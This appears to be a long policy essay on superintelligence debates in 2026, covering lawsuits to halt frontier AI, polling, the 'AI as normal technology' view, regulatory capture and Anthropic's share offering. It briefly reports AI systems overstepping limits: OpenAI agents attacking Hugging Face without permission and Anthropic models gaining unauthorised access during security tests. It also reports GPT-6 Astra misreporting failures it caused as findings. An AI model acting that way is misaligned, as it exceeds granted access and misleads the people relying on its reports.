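On 13 November Bot Mutiny found no court ruling and no response from any defendant, and no later report of either has appeared. Some state governments are seeking narrower orders. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight other states asked courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it could ensure they were aligned with human values.

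Several of the companies now face opposing lawsuits, since the consumers who sued in September accuse them of illegally agreeing to slow down. But the two cases are compatible. Huamani notes that the consumers do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, and a company obeying a court order would not be making an agreement with its competitors.

### Bengio's appeal to employees

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI and a signatory of the 2025 statement, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but had "no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Altman and Amodei also spoke, and Altman said, "We have a choice in front of us."

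In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argued on 8 October that if AI company executives have a choice, they should not act as though competition leaves them none. He wrote that no country or company is prepared to build self-improving AI safely, so he rejected both the argument that the United States must build it before China and each company's belief that only it can be trusted to build it first. If he is right, winning the race does not help, though someone who thinks a careful company is much more likely than a careless one to build it safely could still want the careful one to win.

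Bengio acknowledged that employees have reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. Safety-minded staff can also change what a company does, as OpenAI's employees did when they objected to Brockman's political donations. If they all left, the people who remained might care less about safety. But Bengio thinks safety teams are not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. He also quoted Jacob Coxon, who had recently quit Anthropic and described "almost resignation" among colleagues who thought the race would continue whatever they did.

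Bengio has an interest in this too. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he invited researchers to join it. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. His appeal therefore also serves to recruit for LawZero, though this does not refute his argument. People who want to leave a company but keep some influence over it could also do as Benton did and move to METR, which assesses Anthropic's models.

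### What the polls asked

Polling that the Future of Life Institute published with its statement comes closest to measuring support for a ban. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64 per cent agreed with the statement's position and 5 per cent supported the status quo, which leaves nearly a third who chose neither. The majority is large partly because the position includes waiting until scientists think superintelligence is safe, and few people would say they want it sooner.

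Two later polls asked Americans different questions. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026).

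Neither figure measures support for a ban. Amodei thinks AI is developing too fast and is concerned about human survival, yet he calls a halt undesirable. Someone who wants a 60-day wait between models would give AP-NORC the same answer as someone who wants to close the laboratories. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent groups together people who are very or somewhat worried, and concern about a danger does not show which remedy a person wants. To measure support for a ban, pollsters would have to ask about one directly, and preferably mention its drawbacks and what would happen if China refused to join.

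The polls are more useful for judging the statement's second condition, strong public buy-in. Nearly three-quarters of Americans worry that future AI could threaten human survival, which makes it hard to claim such buy-in for superintelligence.

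## The argument that AI is a normal technology

Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence and the companies trying to build it agree that it may be near. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, disagree. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argued that AI is a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, and that it will transform society over decades. They cited OpenAI's 2023 post on governing superintelligence as an example of the outlook they oppose. In November 2025, OpenAI used their phrase "normal technology" for one of the two possible futures it described.

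Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology" to describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They present this as the median outcome and accept that they may be wrong.

### From invention to adoption

Forecasts of superintelligence mostly concern what AI will be able to do. Narayanan and Kapoor call this first stage invention, and they separate it from innovation, in which companies build products, and from adoption, in which people and organisations start using them. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, splits adoption in two and illustrates the sequence with software:

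1. Researchers develop large language models.
2. Companies build a product with them, such as an AI code editor.
3. Early users make simple apps with the editor.
4. Society adapts, and extremely personalised software becomes common.

Different factors limit the speed of each stage. A model that usually writes good code still needs a product that deals with its mistakes, and users need time to learn what it does well. The last stage can be the slowest because it may require new laws or reorganised institutions, which no single user can bring about. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

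Narayanan also uses the electrification of factories as an example. The first American power stations opened in the 1880s, but the large gains in factory productivity came about forty years later. Owners had first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and left the rest of the factory unchanged. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

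Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that people may be slow to use a model after it becomes available. They are answering the objection that AI can spread faster than electricity did, because hundreds of millions of people can get a new model on the day of its release without waiting for power stations to be built. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users were using them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 per cent between 2023 and 2024. Both figures are too old to describe AI use in late 2026, but they show why the number of people with access to a model is a poor measure of how much it has changed their work.

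### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the concept of superintelligence, which they consider incoherent or impossible depending on the definition. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes them as saying that relying on such "slippery concepts" has clouded people's thinking. They instead distinguish between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is what it can bring about in the world. A brilliant adviser with no budget, staff or legal authority has great capability but little power. On this view, people and organisations could stay in charge of very capable AI, and more and more human work would consist of controlling it.

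"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that biology does not fix human ability. People forecast elections better than their ancestors could because they have polls, statistics and computers, and AI adds to these tools. On this view, a comparison of AI with humans should let the humans use AI. OpenAI's April 2026 definition of superintelligence also compares AI with humans who use AI, so the company has adopted a standard supported by the arguments of one of its main critics.

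Definitions of superintelligence vary as much as this criticism suggests, but an individual definition can still be coherent. Good's idea of a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity is clear enough, even if nobody ever builds one. The distinction between capability and power is more useful, because it directs attention to the permissions people give AI systems. Its weakness is that a capable system may obtain power nobody gave it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, though they had no permission to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better security would have stopped them, and that the damage was minimal. That answer is convincing for those agents, but it applies to more capable ones only if defenders stay ahead of them.

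### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does most of its good and harm when people deploy it, so governments should worry less about how fast developers improve it. They want policy to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

Narayanan and Kapoor developed this position in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepted their view of the labour market but thought AI's risks were abnormal enough to justify stopping companies from selling dangerous models. Narayanan and Kapoor consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people before there is evidence of harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The Commerce Department's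 order against Anthropic's two newest models a few weeks later did at least the last of these.

The main practical objection from those who see AI as a normal technology is that restrictions on it would not hold. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on enriched uranium, which is hard to make, but the methods for building AI are widely known and other developers soon catch up with the leaders. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, that the best freely downloadable model in October was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. To keep a dangerous ability scarce for longer than that, a government would have to restrict downloadable models too, and perhaps research.

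Resilience would mean helping hospitals, schools and power companies find flaws in their computers, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures work regardless of who built the AI model an attacker uses. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and that defenders benefited because they could use the same programs as attackers.

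| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | People who expect superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Should governments block dangerous models? | Rarely, and only with a strong justification | Amodei: yes, if the risk to the public is unacceptable |
| Should AI improve more slowly? | The speed matters less than how people use it | Amodei: yes, without a halt; MIRI's researchers: halt worldwide |
| Should society strengthen its defences? | Yes, as the main response | OpenAI and Anthropic: yes, together with rules for developers |
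| Can international controls work? | They would constantly erode | OpenAI in 2023: inspect the largest projects |

The two sides agree on more than the table shows. Narayanan and Kapoor say that transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers appeal to people with either view. California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 are therefore reasonably consistent with the view of AI as a normal technology, while SB 1047 is not. A review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell adds that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against aggressive safety laws does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

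Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of adoption raises a problem for resilience. They acknowledge that an attacker can skip "the slow process of organizational adoption", while hospitals and small utilities change slowly. If a criminal can use a new model in its first week and a hospital needs three years to replace its software, slow adoption makes the danger worse. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access may help in the short run and that testing before release could give defenders time. A six-month lead is long enough to fix many known flaws, but far too short to rebuild a hospital's computer network. The length of the lead therefore matters to both policies, because it limits what restriction can achieve and determines how long defenders have to prepare.

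They also admit that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. A president can restrict a handful of companies with one order, while strengthening thousands of organisations takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. This makes restriction tempting, but it also weakens the case for relying on resilience alone.

### Replies from people who expect rapid change

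The best-known opponents of the normal-technology view wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which self-improving AI overtakes people within a few years. One of them, the blogger Scott Alexander, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which predicts that AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement in the next 2 to 10 years. The resulting models would be so capable that present judgements about what AI cannot do would no longer matter.

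Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI come from outside the system. Even if a model could redesign itself, its use would still depend on clinical trials, building permits and customers' decisions. This is a good reason to doubt that a sudden jump in capability would transform the whole economy within months, but a weaker reason to doubt that the jump would be dangerous, because a system could cause harm without going through these steps.

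Others have accepted that change may be slow but still rejected the label. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but argues that the gradual arrival of AI's effects does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that broad automation of human work would be highly abnormal even if it took decades.

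Narayanan and Kapoor say that by "normal" they never meant mundane or predictable. They say "AI as Technology" might have been a better title, except that it would not have conveyed their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence. If AI could eventually do most human jobs and still count as normal, then much of the dispute concerns speed and control, which matter most for deciding what a government should do this year.

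Narayanan's position was slightly more conditional in 2026 than in 2025. The September 2025 guide says the framework applies "even in the face of hypothetical developments such as self-improvement", although a footnote concedes that the authors are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved. In a July 2026 conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He also explained why he was not very worried about it. In August, he and Kapoor published results from two case studies, which *At a glance* describes as early evidence that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

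### What AI could do by late 2026

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes it look less likely that AI capability has a ceiling just above present human ability. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

AI's success in mathematics is not evidence that adoption will be fast, because mathematics lacks most of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A proof needs no customers, factory or regulator, and a computer can check every step. They had also written that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expected slow effects even if capabilities advanced rapidly. This is consistent, but it means that laboratory achievements cannot count against their main prediction, which has to be tested on how quickly people put AI to use.

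In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor made one prediction about capability that outsiders can check, which is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. They think good forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can know in advance. Alexander replied that there was no evolutionary reason for people to be as good at forecasting as possible.

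Recent contests have come close to testing this. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring but had been 20 points a year earlier. AI had caught up quickly, as Alexander would expect, but had not pulled ahead of the professionals. If the scores stay level for several years, that would support the idea of a limit, but two seasons are too few to tell whether AI has reached one or is in the process of overtaking the professionals.

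Epoch AI's tests of ordinary office work also measure capability, and their results are less impressive than the proof. In October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65 per cent of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra, one of those two, gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

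Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82. If the two rounds are comparable, the top score rose by 17 points in about a month. But even at 82 per cent, a person still has to find and fix what the AI got wrong, which can take much of the time the AI saved.

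These results concern the second stage in Narayanan and Kapoor's sequence, turning a capable model into a product that someone can rely on. They do not show slow adoption, since Epoch was trying to automate the work. Epoch had dropped basic chart-making from the test because a Claude model could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step. A small group of AI specialists can evidently adopt a tool almost as soon as it is good enough, but a hospital or a ministry would probably take much longer.

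Both sides can find support in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), which describes Anthropic's newest public model as "almost" AGI. Mollick defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. He adds that this excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

### Coding and jobs

Software development is a better test of adoption because the tools are good and few regulations restrict them. Claude now writes most of the code at Anthropic, which shows that one organisation can hand over a large task to AI quickly. But Anthropic makes the tool, understands it better than its customers do and has strong reasons to use it.

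In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) describe knowledge work as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering. They argue that AI compresses the executing layer, but that better models alone will not overcome the barriers to automating deciding and delivering.

Suppose a programmer at Halden, the hypothetical AI company, works 40 hours a week and spends 16 of them writing code. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, those 16 hours shrink to 1.6 and the week's work takes 25.6 hours, so the programmer can produce about 56 per cent more in a full week. Even if coding took no time, the other 24 hours of work would limit the gain to 67 per cent.

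This explains why a large improvement in coding can produce a much smaller improvement in output. Programmers could still lose their jobs. If Halden's customers wanted no more software than before, the company could do the same work with 64 per cent of its programmers. Their jobs are safe only if cheaper software creates enough new demand and AI does not learn to do the deciding and delivering as well. People who expect superintelligence think AI will learn to do those tasks.

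HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) that unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November, although hiring had stalled. This is evidence against the claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment, and it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow economic effects. But the unemployment rate is a poor measure of what AI can do, because it would be much the same if AI were weak, strong but slowly adopted by employers, or creating about as many jobs as it removed. It can also miss young people who stay in education because few employers are hiring.

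Low unemployment doesn't refute the prediction of rapid self-improvement either. In the AI Futures Project's account, the sudden change comes after AI can automate AI research, so the economy could look ordinary until shortly before that change. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* in November that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also that they might not.

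Evidence about AI research itself would therefore best separate the two views. METR found that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled, which is more than one might expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's August case studies. But their claim was about open-ended research, and AI could double a laboratory's speed by doing routine work while people still choose the experiments. If the speed doubles again and people make fewer of the choices, the exception Narayanan allowed for in July will start to matter a great deal.

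### Does superintelligence distract from present harms?

Some critics focus more on the effects of discussing superintelligence than on whether it is possible. The AI Now Institute, which researches the technology industry's power, argues that the subject draws attention away from harms that AI already causes and from the growing power of the companies that sell it. This criticism became common in 2023, when warnings of extinction were in the news. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lists several examples, including an article in The Guardian in which an expert called such warnings a distraction.

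The claim that companies talk about superintelligence to distract from AI's current problems is separate from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. A person could believe that superintelligence is close and still think companies mention it to avoid questions about biased hiring software, or could think AI is entirely normal and see no sign that anybody is distracted.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the charge that talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. They were then asked how much they worried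 about different risks.

Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more to begin with. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, in which people have a fixed amount of worry, so worrying more about one danger means worrying less about others. But the headlines were a brief exposure, and years of speeches and company papers could have a different effect.

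The experiments are much weaker evidence about legislators. A reader can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but a committee with ten days for hearings can only give one subject an extra day by taking it from another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the result leaves open how institutions distribute funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites research by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

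Most of the 781 state AI bills that OpenAI counted in 2025 did not concern frontier risks, so American legislatures have not ignored present harms. But concern about future systems could still help weaken rules on present ones through a bargain in Congress, even if every legislator cared about both. The draft Great American AI Act, for example, combines federal frontier rules with a block on state laws. If a bill like that passed, it could cancel state protections against ordinary misuse of AI.

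The part of the charge about corporate power needs different evidence, because Hoes and Gilardi measured people's worries, not companies' gains. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces how people have used the idea of AI to decide where resources should go. Anthropic's request for 50 gigawatts of new electric power, which it based on a forecast, is a clear case. Talk of superintelligence can also draw attention to the companies' power. The campaign for a ban does this by demanding public consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Whether such talk helps or hurts the companies therefore depends partly on who raises the subject and what they ask for.

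## Belief and commercial interest across the cases

AI companies have mostly agreed that AI will soon surpass people, but they have asked governments for very different things. The table compares the main cases since 2023, including challenges from outside the industry.

| Case | Premise | Request | Cost or gain to the company | Who took up the wording | Who took up the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
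| OpenAI, 2023 | AI could exceed experts in most fields within ten years | Licences and international inspectors | Little burden on the products of the time, more later | Mainly critics | No government |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | AGI is close and China is catching up | Voluntary testing, no state frontier rules, fair use | Large gain | OpenAI borrowed the White House's wording | White House, in part |
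| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI may arrive by 2027 | Chip controls, federal testing, 50 gigawatts | Gain from energy, small cost from testing | Anthropic also borrowed the White House's wording | White House, except on chips |
| State laws, 2024–2026 | Future models could cause mass casualties | OpenAI moved from opposition to support, and Anthropic changed less | Small cost, mostly for existing practices | Legislators, who preferred "frontier" to "superintelligence" | California, New York, Illinois |
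| OpenAI, April 2026 | The transition has begun | Wealth fund, capital taxes, a bigger grid, audits | Gain from the grid and wider access, other costs undecided | Mainly journalists and critics | Some officials, who often had similar ideas already |
| Anthropic, June and October 2026 | Powerful AI is likely in a year or two | Compulsory tests and a power to block models | Small extra cost, and the October draft made blocking harder | No clear example | Senate negotiators discussed similar powers |
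| Amodei on pacing, autumn 2026 | AI has begun to improve itself | Slower development and a legal speed limit | Some delay, though the leader could keep its lead | Altman | Anthropic, with a 14-day wait |
| White House accord, September 2026 | A "new era of Super Intelligence" | Voluntary controls and audits | Very small cost and free praise | Federal agencies, unevenly | Six companies |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Even an aligned superintelligence may be uncontrollable | Shared limits on intelligence | Would cost the leading company most | No clear example | Nobody yet |
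| Campaign for a ban, since 2025 | Nobody can control superintelligence | Prohibition | Would end the companies' main plan | Over 70,000 signatories | No government |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, since 2025 | AI will change society over decades | Stronger defences, few bans | Would spare developers most restrictions | OpenAI, for one of its two scenarios | Disclosure laws partly match |

Governments more readily granted AI companies' requests when these placed little burden on the companies themselves. Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan* judged that the administration was ready to give the major AI companies nearly everything they had asked for in 2025, apart from copyright exemptions. That slightly overstates their success, since Anthropic did not get the chip controls it had asked for. No legislature has made the companies pay into a wealth fund or develop models more slowly.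 Illinois's audits are the main exception to this pattern, which could mean that the companies have great influence, or only that officials prefer measures that few people oppose.

### Sincere belief

If the companies' leaders believe their forecasts, we should expect that they were giving warnings before their companies existed, and that some of the policies they ask for would hurt those companies.

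The warnings pass this test fairly well. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote the warning about superhuman machine intelligence that Senator Blumenthal later read to him. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* at Google in 2016, about five years before he co-founded Anthropic. Neither invented the danger to advertise a finished product. Zuckerberg does less well on the test, because he began writing about superintelligence in 2025, while Meta was hiring researchers to build it.

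Amodei's November call for a law against full recursive self-improvement is the most surprising of the requests that would bind the company making them. Anthropic had published its share prospectus five weeks earlier, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from it that recursive self-improvement is the company's core business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The law would leave much of that plan intact, because it targets self-improvement without human involvement, and it would restrict rivals too. Even so, a company that did not believe in the danger would have little reason to ask for such a law.

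Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also shows that the company will risk revenue for a principle. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that in February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after it refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a national security risk. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. The dispute is not evidence about superintelligence, because the principle concerns what governments may do with AI.

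OpenAI's move from licences to voluntary testing between 2023 and 2025 is the hardest change to explain by belief. Anthropic's October draft bill, which only Congress could have tightened, is also hard to explain that way.

Sincere belief is also hard to rule out as a motive, because it can justify almost any request. Someone who thinks superintelligence is coming, and that their own company would build it most safely, will want that company to have more electricity, fewer lawsuits and weaker rivals. A request can therefore be both profitable and sincere. Executives may also find it easy to believe that the world needs their company to win, since they would benefit if it did.

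### Regulatory capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation, such as licences that keep newcomers out, for their own benefit. They succeed because a few firms share the benefit while the whole public shares the cost. Suppose a rule is worth $100 million a year to Halden, the hypothetical AI company, and costs 340 million Americans the same amount in total. Each American loses about 29 cents a year. Halden has a strong incentive to hire lobbyists, but hardly anyone will write to Congress over so small a loss.

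Another economist, Bruce Yandle, added in 1983 that such rules pass more easily when they also have respectable supporters. He called the two groups "bootleggers and Baptists", after American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained because their legal competitors had to close. In 2023, Marc Andreessen cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and executives who would profit from restrictions as the bootleggers. But Andreessen has an interest too, because his firm invests in companies that strict rules might burden. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, cite him among those whose accusations of regulatory capture seem self-serving.

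Stigler's theory predicts that leading developers will ask for costly rules that cover everyone. Altman's 2023 request for licences and the burden that Anthropic's June framework would place on medium-sized developers both partly fit this prediction. However, OpenAI wanted to exempt weaker models, and Anthropic companies with little revenue. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed California's SB 1047, although they could have borne its costs more easily than smaller rivals. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for new barriers to competition, and have more often used existing rules to their advantage.

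Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 and found little concern about barriers to competition. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. Only three interviewees discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One said the idea "just simply doesn't apply" to training runs that cost a billion dollars, presumably because the expense already keeps newcomers out. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Most also thought companies had not yet captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had.

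The interviewees identified several ways in which companies exert this influence:

| Channel | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

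Agenda-setting is the channel closest to the transition framing, but the interviewees' examples of it were mainly about the race with China, the supposed conflict between safety and innovation, and companies' voluntary safety policies.

Some of these findings are out of date. One interviewee said that AI companies were not yet seeking protection from competitors because their products had not succeeded commercially. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so that reason no longer applies. Donations have also become far more important since the AI industry set up its super PACs.

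Wei and colleagues define capture more broadly than Stigler did, to include any policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, whether the rule is too strict or too lax. Without a standard of comparison, critics could call almost any rule capture, because strict rules burden newcomers and lax ones spare the largest firms. For New York's RAISE Act, the standard is the version the legislature passed, which included an audit requirement that was later removed in negotiations under industry influence. This is the best evidence of capture among the cases. The White House accord was also weak, but the administration already preferred light regulation, so the companies may not have had to persuade it.

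Delaying regulation can also be a form of capture. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares calls for more evidence before regulating AI with tactics that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used to put off regulation. Amodei makes the same kind of argument when he says that strict rules would have been premature in 2023. But he asked for strict rules once he thought the evidence had arrived, which a company that only wanted delay would not have done.

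### What public records show

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common categories were influencing public discussion and evading existing laws or interpreting them contentiously. Companies and governments most often justified these practices by saying that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape or harms the national interest.

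These are ordinary arguments against regulation, and none depends on superintelligence. An industry can evidently resist rules without the transition framing. That framing may be more useful for requests that need a larger justification, such as a new electricity grid. Birhane and colleagues describe capture as an emergency, but they say their study does not measure how much of it occurs.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested whether companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence. They analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI consultations. Businesses wrote more of these comments than any other group, but supported them with less evidence. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited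 research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

The result counts against one form of capture, as Tran and colleagues conclude, but not against others. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal and government sources much more often than individual companies did. Companies can also persuade officials in meetings that leave no public comment. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules in which Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text, so comments may be a poor place to look for influence of any kind.

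### Marketing to customers, staff and investors

Talk of superintelligence can sell AI even when it sounds alarming. A customer may assume that a model capable of hacking into banks is also good at programming. Amodei says some recruits choose Anthropic because of its safety practices. The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that discussing existential risk had unusually little commercial downside for Anthropic because it set the company apart from its competitors.

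If marketing were the main explanation, companies would adjust the message to each audience and drop it when it cost them money. Zuckerberg's letter fits this explanation because it presents superintelligence as a personal assistant that goes well with Meta's glasses. OpenAI's April paper fits less well because it proposes taxing capital gains, which investors do not usually welcome.

Commercial interest does not explain Anthropic's warnings well, because they now work against the company. The nonprofits that want a court to freeze AI development quote them in their complaint. The warnings also contribute to a public backlash that some industry leaders fear, and Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman", a reputation that could hurt a company that wants government contracts. Commercial interest also does not explain Musk's declaration that superintelligence had arrived, since he made it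 after a competitor's model proved the Riemann hypothesis and so promoted the competitor's product.

### The share offerings

The transition framing is worth more money with investors than with any other audience. On 1 June, nine days before Amodei proposed compulsory testing, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. Karpf cites a news report from August that Anthropic saw a total addressable market of $30 trillion. That is roughly a quarter of the world's annual output and about 450 times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. The figure makes sense only if AI can do a large share of the world's paid work. Anthropic therefore needs investors to believe in something like the transition, whether or not they also believe in the danger.

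Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October, kept the leaked version's warning of existential risks alongside a path to a $2 trillion valuation. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the company also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus.

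Readers disagreed about whether Anthropic had said too much or too little. Mills thought its warnings went further than any other company's in modern history. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger. Both can be right, because Mills compared Anthropic with other companies, while Mowshowitz compared the prospectus with what Anthropic's own leaders say. Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 per cent, which is much starker than a warning that it "could" happen. If fear of extinction helped to sell shares, Anthropic would presumably have emphasised the risk more.

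Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. He wants AI companies to publish a second kind of prospectus for the public. This would fill a gap, because a danger can be grave for the public yet cost shareholders very little.

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, more than any previous offering. The shares sold for $83, opened at $111.50 and briefly valued Anthropic at over $2 trillion. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that they closed at just over $97. Investors may have thought a catastrophe unlikely. They may also have reasoned that the value of their shares would matter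 little if one happened.

Outside shareholders will have limited power to make Anthropic put profit first. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the founders' company 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The founders therefore can't easily blame shareholders if Anthropic releases a dangerous model, although the company still has to compete for customers and pay for computing power.

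OpenAI postponed its own offering. Basu reports that Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". This reason makes sense, since pressure from new shareholders might make it harder for a company to delay a model. But OpenAI was also raising money from private investors, which made waiting much easier, and the delay let it put off publishing its prospectus. Altman's explanation may be true, but the decision is only modest evidence for it.

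### Why the warning in a prospectus is weak evidence

Investors can sue over omissions but have little to gain from complaining that a warning was too gloomy, so companies have good reason to include every serious risk their lawyers can think of. Writing an extinction warning does not require inside knowledge or sincere belief. Semafor journalists tried to draft one in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), more than six weeks before Anthropic published its own.

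Such a warning should do little to change a reader's estimate of whether a company believes AI could end humanity. Suppose 99 per cent of companies that believe this would include the warning, and so would 90 per cent of those that do not. A reader who starts at 50 per cent should then move only to about 52 per cent. If 40 per cent of believers would delay a valuable model for safety, but only 10 per cent of the others would, a delay should move the same reader from 50 to 80 per cent.

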